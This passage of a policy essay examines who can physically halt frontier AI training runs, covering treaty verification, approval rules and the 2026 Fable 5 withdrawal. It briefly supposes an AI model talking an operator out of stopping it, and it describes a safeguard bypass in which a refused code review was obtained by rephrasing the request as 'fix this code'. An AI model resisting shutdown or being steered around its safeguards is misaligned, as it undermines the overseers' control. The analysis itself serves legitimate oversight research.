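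Two later papers describe the step in much the same way. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, states might power off or disconnect their own chips and let inspectors from rival states verify it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that the operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point, and they consider complete shutdown reliable even when other checks leave doubts. That is optimistic for a site with several buildings, batteries in the racks and its own turbines. Their paper also assesses only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and sovereignty problems, which are the main difficulty when a host refuses.

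One clause in Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft departs from this division of labour. It lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a shutdown of their own chips, but other members would have to accept a foreign-controlled shutdown that they could not block. They might agree, because the draft's presumption is that members may buy AI chips and non-members may not.

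A separate edition, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains the same power-off clause, again without specifying who cuts the power, but does not list remote deactivation. An international agency with a 15-member council replaces the council of two.

### Checking that a site is off

Inspectors can verify that chips are off much more easily than they can verify that running chips are not training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes it as difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state is trying to hide it. At a site that is supposed to be off, any large power use is suspicious. The host would have to hide its power use rather than what the chips were doing, and running dummy loads would only add to what it had to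 hide.

| Method | Evidence that the chips are off | Host's cooperation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Demand falls to what storage, lighting and remaining cooling need | Needed for meters on site | Misses a hidden generator or second supply |
| Heat | The cooling equipment gives off little heat | Not needed for satellite images | Can miss a small part that is still running |
| Cameras | Breakers stay open and nobody moves the chips | Needed | Shows only what the camera faces |
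| Visits | Inspectors find no voltage at the racks and count the chips | Needed | Shows one moment, unless inspectors stay |

Power and heat readings are good at showing whether a whole site is running, but poor at showing whether a small part of it still is. Suppose a site with 100,000 GPUs has shut down, and inspectors can account for all but 1 MW of the power it still draws. At 700 watts each, about 1,400 GPUs could run on that megawatt, ignoring the power used by the rest of their servers. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. Because a prohibited run could continue while the site looked shut down from outside, inspectors have to go in or have cameras there.

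The IAEA already combines several of these methods. Scher and colleagues cite its figures, which list more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A seal would suit a breaker well. The site operator's padlock keeps the breaker open, and an inspector's seal across the mechanism shows whether anyone has closed it since the last visit. The inspectors don't need a key, so the host doesn't give a foreign power the means to switch anything on or off.

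Permanent inspectors would be better still, and they have a domestic precedent. The NRC stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, as Scher and colleagues point out. A state may find it much harder to accept foreigners in the same role. To make this easier, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities.

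At undeclared sites, inspectors first have to get in. Once the Executive Council calls for a "challenge inspection", the draft gives the host 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so it could finish a small prohibited run before the inspectors arrived. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same cluster 29 days, which leaves more time to catch it.

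A host would have less reason to refuse if it could stop training but keep selling the use of existing models. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this by limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a very slow connection to the rest of the site. The slow connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the gradients that training requires. Inspectors could check the cabling, and the host would keep much of its income. But Ansari cites a warning that such limits may become less useful as methods for training over slow connections improve.

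### Four test cases

How well the premises hold depends on who owns the cluster and what the host wants from it.

| Premise | US-owned cluster in the Gulf | A state's secret project | One run in two states | Host at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody at the site has to act | Holds | Holds, but that person works for the project | Holds at both sites | Holds, but the staff may have fled |
| Only the host can compel people there | Holds at the site, though the home state can reach the developer | Holds, and shields the project | Holds for each host, at its own site only | Holds in law, but may fail in practice |
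| No state installs a foreign trigger | Holds, and counts against both states as holders | Holds most strongly | Holds, so neither host can stop the other's site | Holds, but an enemy can stop the site by force |
| The host bears the local consequences | Holds for the grid, while the developer loses the training | Holds for a stop, but a failed stop may harm everyone | Each host bears only its own share | Holds more strongly than in peacetime |
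| Misuse stays on the host's territory | Fails | True of a wrongful stop, which is not the main danger here | Fails, because the other site's work suffers | Fails if allies depend on the site |

#### A US-owned cluster in the Gulf

OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 are the partners in Stargate UAE, a planned 1,000 MW cluster in Abu Dhabi. TechSpot reports that the first 200 MW were due in 2026 and could power roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. The cluster is part of a campus meant to eventually reach 5,000 MW, nearly five times Epoch AI's capacity estimate for New Carlisle.

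The host's legal power is clearest in this case. Brookings notes that governments may have the authority to make companies on their territory disclose data or change their operations, and stopping a training run would be one such change. The United States can pressure OpenAI, but it has no comparable hold over G42's technicians. According to Asia Society, OpenAI says it developed the deal in "close coordination" with the US government, so Washington may have had a chance to negotiate terms for a stop while the project still needed its support.

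Each state has a reason to reject the other as holder of the switch. The Emirates would probably refuse a switch that Washington could operate. For Washington, letting an Emirati official open the breakers would likewise give a foreign power a kill switch over an American model. This objection to foreign control doesn't favour either state, but the host has the advantage that the breakers are on its soil.

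The effects of misuse would not stay local in this case. A wrongful stop in Abu Dhabi would interrupt an American company's training run and perhaps its service to customers in other countries. The host could also threaten a stop in a diplomatic dispute, or even for extortion. A Brookings paper adds that such leverage would be hard to undo because moving the infrastructure is so expensive. The paper, the first in a series, lists risks but does not yet estimate how likely they are. A developer with recent checkpoints and spare chips at home would have much less to fear.

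#### A state's own secret project

If a government secretly trains a model on its own territory, the government that other states want to stop also controls the stop mechanism. Its exclusive power over its territory then protects the training run, because nobody else may lawfully enter. The host-state argument has no remedy for this, because the stop mechanism is held only by the government that has decided not to use it.

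Other states would first have to find the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because of the centres' cooling equipment. Smaller ones may escape notice. Chip sales records help but are incomplete. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but there are enough of them to include a very large hidden cluster.

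The draft treaty's challenge inspections are weakest against the states most able to run such a project. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. In the edition on the book's website, an inspection needs approval from only a majority of the 15 council members. Barnett also expects that states may refuse to open military data centres, an obvious place for a secret cluster. An insider may be more useful than an inspector, and Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to people who report hidden chips or prohibited training.

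If other states found the project and the host still refused to stop it, they could only use pressure or force. The edition of the draft on the book's website would authorise "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips and military strikes on the hardware. These actions could start a war, and the draft's clause that members shall not treat them as provocation would do little to prevent one.

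#### One run spread over two states

Developers can already divide a training run between distant sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest Llama 3 model is 40 times that size, so this is limited evidence that the most advanced models could be trained this way. But Microsoft's dedicated fibre between its own sites suggests that a company with enough money does not have to rely on ordinary internet speeds.

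Suppose a training run uses two equally large sites in different states, and one host state cuts the power to its site. The effect depends on how the developer has divided the model. If each site has a complete copy, the other site continues the run at about half the speed, as it would after a hardware failure. If each site has only part of the model, the whole run halts, because every training step needs results from both.

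Even then, the halt may not last, because the surviving site may have stored a checkpoint of the complete model. Engineers could rearrange the model to fit that site's chips, load the checkpoint and resume at roughly half speed. This might take hours or days, depending on how well they had prepared. A lasting stop therefore requires both hosts to cut the power or secure the checkpoints, however the developer has arranged the run.

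Using the earlier illustrative figures, suppose each host carries out a justified stop 95% of the time, makes a wrongful stop in 1% of years, and acts independently of the other:

| | A complete copy at each site | The model divided between the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if one host stops | Training continues at about half speed | Training halts until the other site can run the whole model |
| Chance that a justified order halts all training at once | 90% | 99.75% |
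| Chance per year that wrongful stops halt all training | At most 0.01% | 2% |
| Needed for a lasting stop | Both hosts | Both hosts |

A developer who wants protection from either government would keep a complete copy of the model at each site, which makes a justified stop harder. Methods for training over slow connections usually do this anyway, so the arrangement that is hardest to stop may also become the most common one across borders.

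The assumption that the hosts act independently is doubtful. The first host to stop loses its income from the cluster, while the other keeps the model and perhaps gains the customers. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to stop, even if both would prefer the run to end. They could agree in advance on a time to stop and cut the link between the sites before then. If the link stayed up, the developer could send the latest state of the model to the site still running.

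Under the draft treaty, neither host would have an excuse to wait. Chips networked to work together count as one cluster, even if they are in different places, and each state is responsible for what happens within its jurisdiction. For restricted research, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three states would have to prevent their part of the activity. But a shared legal duty doesn't let one host open the other's breakers, so the run can still continue if either host refuses to act.

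#### A host at war

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 were in effect a hard stop that no rule had provided for. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, ride-hailing and payment services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours. Even if a state refuses to install a foreign-controlled switch, it can't always prevent a foreign power from destroying a site's transformers or cooling.

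The war also showed that a host state may suffer for another government's decisions. On 3 April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to strike the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Guards had singled out the site by name. The Emirates would have suffered the damage from a decision made in Washington. This strengthens the host's claim to a say over what runs on its territory and when it should stop.

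War makes the site staff less dependable, however, because they may have to leave while the chips are still running, and then nobody can work the physical stop. A standing rule could require them to open the breakers and lock them before they go, but an enemy could then stop the cluster just by making a credible threat. That risk would outweigh the benefit at a site that serves banks and hospitals. The rule makes more sense for a training run that might be dangerous if nobody supervised it, since checkpoints limit what the developer would lose.

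The host may also become less willing to shut down a cluster. Iranian state media claimed that the Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A government that relied on a cluster for its own defence would be unlikely to switch it off at an inspector's request. The inspectors would probably have left by then, so other states would have to use satellite images and whatever meters still worked to judge whether the cluster was running.

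If the host state lost the territory, its legal authority over the site would have little practical effect. An occupying army could order the technicians to keep the run going, or take the stored checkpoints and continue the run elsewhere. Locked breakers would delay its use of the site but not its removal of the checkpoints. To prevent theft of the model, the developer would have to encrypt the checkpoints beforehand and keep the keys in another country.

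## Misuse and error by the holder, and the safeguards

Any holder of a physical stop, whether a ministry, a site operator or the developer itself, can abuse it, use it by mistake, or fail to use it when it is needed. Requiring a second signature makes abuse and mistakes less likely but makes it more likely that nobody acts in time, so the choice of safeguards depends on which failure matters most. In peacetime, a host government could abuse a stop by using it as a pretext to enter the building and copy the model. Keeping the encryption keys abroad would also protect the developer against that.

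### How a holder can go wrong

An official may be able to extort money from the owner just by threatening a stop. Two idle weeks would cost the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example about $100 million, so the owner might prefer to pay the official $20 million. The threat is strongest when the official also decides when the stop ends. If the owner pays quietly, there is no stop to investigate.

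A government could also use the stop to help a domestic rival, by halting a foreign company's run shortly before it finishes or by enforcing a rule against one company and not the others. Checkpoints preserve the developer's work, but they don't help much here because the rival can still catch up during a four-week halt.

Political punishment looks similar from outside, except that the target has offended the government, for instance by refusing a contract. The punitive motive is hard to prove because a government can nearly always find a plausible safety reason to stop an advanced AI system, and officials may believe that reason and still welcome the result.

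A stop also gives officials a reason to clear the building, which makes it easier to seize what is inside. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $3 billion. The model is much easier to carry than the chips, since the largest Llama 3 model fits on one portable drive. Officials could describe copying it as preserving evidence, which might be true after a real incident.

Honest errors include believing a false alarm, misreading a technical report and opening the wrong hall's breakers. Heavy penalties do little to prevent them and may make people afraid to act. Failure to act can be innocent, caused by doubt or absence, or deliberate, as when a host protects its own project.

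### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after releasing them. This was a legal order about who could have access to the models, not a physical stop, and it did not halt any training run. The case still shows how a government behaved when it had the power to stop a leading developer's system and used it in a hurry.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according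 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

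The government intended this result. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account of a call that night, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The order was thus used to withdraw a product from Americans as well, although on paper it concerned foreigners.

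The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software.

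#### What each side said

The government argued that a trusted partner had shown a serious danger and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

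Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, gave a similar account. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes her as saying that Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

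This evidence favours Anthropic's account of the bypass, though not all of it is independent, since Anthropic ran the comparison itself and shared the report with Moussouris. On the other side, the letter gave no technical details. According to Axios' US official, two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, later judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Their specialists may have seen a real weakness, or they may have asked for more because a company can hardly refuse while its product is offline.

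#### Punishment, favouritism or error

Some facts suggest that the order was meant as punishment. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". But an official said that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set, which would be a legitimate reason to treat it differently. A government set on punishment could also have kept the controls in place for much longer.

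The evidence that anyone meant to help a rival is weaker. Other companies called the White House, but the reports do not establish what they wanted. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to hurt it. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays an account from Politico, cites a person who said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Many of the facts are consistent with honest error, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Because the public record doesn't settle the motive, a safeguard that required proof of bad faith would have been little use in June.

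#### The staged return

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

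Perez points out that the reopening was structured and depended on evidence. But whoever controls a restart can also demand something in return for allowing it. When the models returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models and a significant amount of computing power for testing. It presented these commitments as cooperation, some of which had begun long before June, and they may well improve safety. A less scrupulous government could use the same position to demand things unrelated to safety.

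### A stop button that nobody pressed

Perez describes a much simpler failure to act, in an escalator death near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody called for help for about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

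The button was there and marked, as the law required, so most of the obstacles to stopping a training run were absent in this case. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts, so the case is unusual. The two riders also tried to help, so they probably cared but didn't think of the button or didn't see it.

A site can reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for the stop on each shift, because a shared duty is easy to leave to somebody else. That person also needs to have practised using the stop.

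Perez adds that a button anyone can press creates the opposite risk, that someone could press it without cause. An escalator that halts suddenly can injure its riders. At a training cluster, a mistaken halt is cheap if it lasts an hour but very expensive if it lasts a month, which is a reason to apply different rules to short and long halts.

### Short halts for anyone, longer halts for few

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules for a hypothetical US government project to develop AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through the duty contact described earlier. The employee might then have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within about an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case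 would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether to extend the halt or resume training.

The proposal follows Toyota's practice of letting any production-line worker who suspects a fault pull a cord that stops the line. It also keeps the duty contact from dealing with the AI model while on duty, so that the model cannot talk the contact out of stopping it.

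Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee who wanted to delay the project could halt it under the guise of a safety concern. One alternative is to make staff request a pause from the compliance team, but even a quick review might take too long. The proposal limits the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour.

A rough calculation suggests that the limit is enough. If 500 people can halt the 100,000-chip cluster, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so needlessly, there would be about five needless halts a year. At $300,000 for an hour of idle chips, they would cost $1.5 million, less than 0.1% of the cluster's $2.6 billion annual running cost. A saboteur could call a halt every day, but the project could suspend that person's right to do so after the second or third unexplained halt.

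The halt that anyone may trigger should be easy to undo, such as pausing the job or unplugging the external links. Opening the breakers could require the shift supervisor's agreement, unless the pause had visibly failed. The rules also need a default for when the hour ends and nobody senior has answered. If training resumes automatically, anyone who can delay the message can defeat the halt, but if it stays stopped, one employee can cause a long halt whenever the managers are asleep. Leaving the run stopped and paying for a manager on call seems better, since an idle night costs a few million dollars and an unanswered alarm may be real.

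### How many holders should have to agree

Longer stops need a rule about how many holders must approve. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of wrongly approving a stop, and fails to approve 5% of the stops that are justified. If the holders decide independently, the chances follow from multiplication:

- **Both of two.** A wrongful stop needs two wrongful approvals: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. A justified stop fails unless both approve: 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.
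- **Either of two.** A wrongful stop needs only one wrongful approval: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. A justified stop fails only if both fail to approve: 0.05² = 0.25%.
- **Two of three.** A wrongful stop needs at least two wrongful approvals: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A justified stop fails if at least two holders fail to approve: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%.

With two holders, any rule that reduces wrongful stops increases failed stops, and vice versa. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, requiring both holders to agree to a stop, rather than letting either act alone, would prevent about two wrongful stops per century and cause about one more failed stop. Requiring both is therefore better only if a wrongful stop does at least half as much harm as a failed one.

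Requiring two of three holders to agree makes both wrongful stops and failed stops less likely than relying on a single holder. It is also better than letting either of two holders act alone, unless a failed stop is more than about 40 times as harmful as a wrongful one. The drawback is that it needs a third person, who must be reachable at night and whose agreement takes time to get.

#### What collusion does to the figures

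Two holders who always act together count as one, as with the governments sharing a licence key, so every rule above goes back to 1% wrongful stops and 5% failed ones. Even a weak connection between holders greatly weakens the protection. The table's columns for shared causes assume that a tenth of each holder's errors come from something that affects all of them at once, such as a common superior or the same misleading report.

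| Rule | Wrongful, independent | Wrongful, a tenth shared | Failed, independent | Failed, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.75% | 9.3% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.73% | 1.09% |

Wrongful stops become about 11 times as frequent under the both-of-two rule and about four times as frequent under the two-of-three rule. Both rules still prevent wrongful stops much better than a single holder does, but their protection depends mostly on how separate the holders really are.

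Corruption is easier to assess by counting the people a briber must win over. If two holders must both agree before a stop, the briber needs both to cause a stop but only one to block it. If either holder can order a stop alone, the briber needs one to cause it and both to block it. If any two of three holders must agree, the briber needs two to cause or block a stop.

The June directive shows how several approvers can provide no more of a check than one. According to the Hindustan Times, the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff met to discuss Fable before the order. But all three worked for President Trump, who directed Lutnick to call Amodei, and all three were reacting to the same warning from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee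 that there had been no formal interagency review and that none was necessary.

For a foreign-owned cluster, more independent holders might be an official of the host state's regulator, the site operator's duty manager, and a judge or technical expert whom neither the regulator nor the operator can dismiss. Each would need their own access to the evidence. The equipment also has to enforce any requirement for two approvals. If one technician has the only key to the switch room and can open every breaker alone, that technician can cut the power without either approval.

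### Expiry dates

The June letter applied "until further notice". An open-ended stop suits an extorter or a vindictive official, because the owner can't wait for it to end. With an expiry date, which the FRONTIER Act would impose in the United States, the holder must justify the stop again or let it lapse. An expiry date would not prevent harm in the first days, such as the seizure of a model, and a rival may need only a short delay to catch up.

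Expiry dates can also end a justified stop too early. Suppose a danger lasts 90 days and the stop expires every 14 days, so the holder has to renew it six times. A single holder who misses 5% of renewals would let the stop lapse too early 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). If any two of three such holders can renew it, and they act independently each time, the figure falls to about 4%. Short expiry periods therefore suit a stop based on thin evidence, and longer ones make sense after somebody has confirmed the danger.

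### Separate authority to restart

Giving the restart decision to a different body makes extortion harder, because the official who ordered the stop can no longer demand payment to end it. It also prevents a tired manager or an impatient developer from resuming a dangerous run. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before training resumed.

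The new body could be slow, too cautious or corrupt. A deadline for its decision would help prevent delay, if it also had to give written reasons for any refusal. Allowing it to impose only conditions that address the danger behind the stop would make it harder for the body to extract unrelated concessions.

A lockout hasp, which electricians already use, can enforce separate authority. It is a metal clasp with holes for several padlocks, and repair crews use it so that nobody can restore the power until every worker has removed their own lock. The restart authority could put its padlock on the breaker beside the site operator's, and neither could then close the breaker alone. But every extra lock gives one more person a veto. If three people each have a 1% chance of wrongly refusing to unlock, a justified restart would be blocked about 3% of the time.

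### Records

In June, the two sides disagreed even about the order of events. The administration described hours of persuasion early on Friday, while an Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Officials said Amodei was at first unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

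A good record would show who asked for the stop, on what evidence, who approved it and when, and several parties would receive copies at once. It would be most useful against favouritism and punishment, because a reviewer could compare how the holder treated similar companies. It would also expose failures to act, if people had to record decisions not to stop. The site could guard against seizure by filming the halls during a stop and listing every chip and drive before and after.

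Records don't prevent misuse as it happens, and a determined official can invent a safety reason for the file. Writing must not delay the stop during an attack, so the person at the breakers could give the reason aloud on a recorded line and leave the full report for later. Some of the evidence may be secret, but an outside reviewer with a security clearance should still be able to read it.

### Court review

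A court can end a stop that has no legal basis, so courts are the main remedy for stops used as punishment or favouritism. The June case suggests that they may achieve little in practice. The US export-control statute (reproduced by FindLaw) exempts most decisions under it from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. Companies therefore mostly cannot make the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily, though they could probably still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

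Suing also has a drawback for a company that depends on the government's goodwill. thezvi, who condemned the order, thought Anthropic would plausibly win in court but that a lawsuit would mostly end the chance of a political settlement. He also argued that the company should have taken Fable down when officials first asked.

A customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued instead. On 23 June it asked a federal court to vacate the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the next company to receive one will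 face the same uncertainty.

Review of a physical stop would have to be faster. A judge on call could hear both sides within 72 hours while the breakers stayed open. For the 100,000-chip cluster, those three days would cost $21.6 million, which is a lot for a false alarm but much less than the cost of a stop of several weeks. This works only if the judge is independent of the official who ordered the stop, and in some host states a foreign developer may doubt that. Courts would also struggle to correct a failure to act, because people outside the site may not know there was anything to stop.

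### Compensation under investment treaties

Many states have signed treaties that protect each other's investors. The treaties typically require the host state to pay compensation if it expropriates an investment, and they often require fair and equitable treatment. An investor can usually take the host state to international arbitration without going through its courts. These protections would be most useful against seizure. If a host state closed a foreign company's cluster and kept the chips, the company would have a strong claim.

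A temporary stop is harder to challenge. Arbitrators generally look for a substantial loss of the investment before they find expropriation, and two idle weeks probably would not qualify. The company would instead have to show unfair treatment, for example that the host country had stopped its site but not that of a local competitor in the same position. Many treaties also have an exception for essential security, which the host would certainly invoke.

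The exception has limits. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite company's rights to radio spectrum, partly for defence reasons, and the company's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim. In 2016 the arbitrators accepted the security argument for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for the rest. They did not set the amount until 2020, nine years after the cancellation. The prospect of such a late award may still deter a government that plans ahead, but the award would come too late for a company that needs its cluster back within a month.

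The treaties protect only foreign investors, so they would have given Anthropic no claim against its own government. The United States has long had no investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates, where Stargate UAE is planned, although an investor may sometimes qualify for protection through a subsidiary in a third country.

The threat of a large award can also deter a justified stop. An official who might cost the treasury $100 million by being wrong will want more certainty than an emergency allows. A site agreement could reduce this effect by fixing in advance what the host pays for an honest mistake, perhaps just the cost of the idle chips for the first few days. The host would then owe full compensation only for abuse. The official should not be personally liable for an honest mistake.

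### Drills

Practice is the most direct remedy for failing to act, and it also reduces honest errors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model the American intelligence system CRITIC, which has carried urgent warnings to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department regularly runs simulations, aiming for delivery in under ten minutes.

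A drill at a training cluster should cover more than delivering the message, since staff also have to verify the order, reach the switch room and open the right breaker. Most drills could end with staff putting a hand on a locked practice switch, and the maintenance tests that open real breakers could double as full rehearsals. Surprise drills measure speed more accurately, but a technician who has been through twenty of them may assume that a real order is another drill. Staff can find out whether an order is a drill when they call back to confirm it.

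Drills can also check the assumptions behind the approval arithmetic, but only slowly. A holder who fails 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Being 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5% requires 59 consecutive successes, or more than a year of weekly drills. Even then, drills measure only speed and competence under exercise conditions. They cannot measure whether a minister would misuse the stop, or whether a technician would open the breakers on a billion-dollar run when the order was real.
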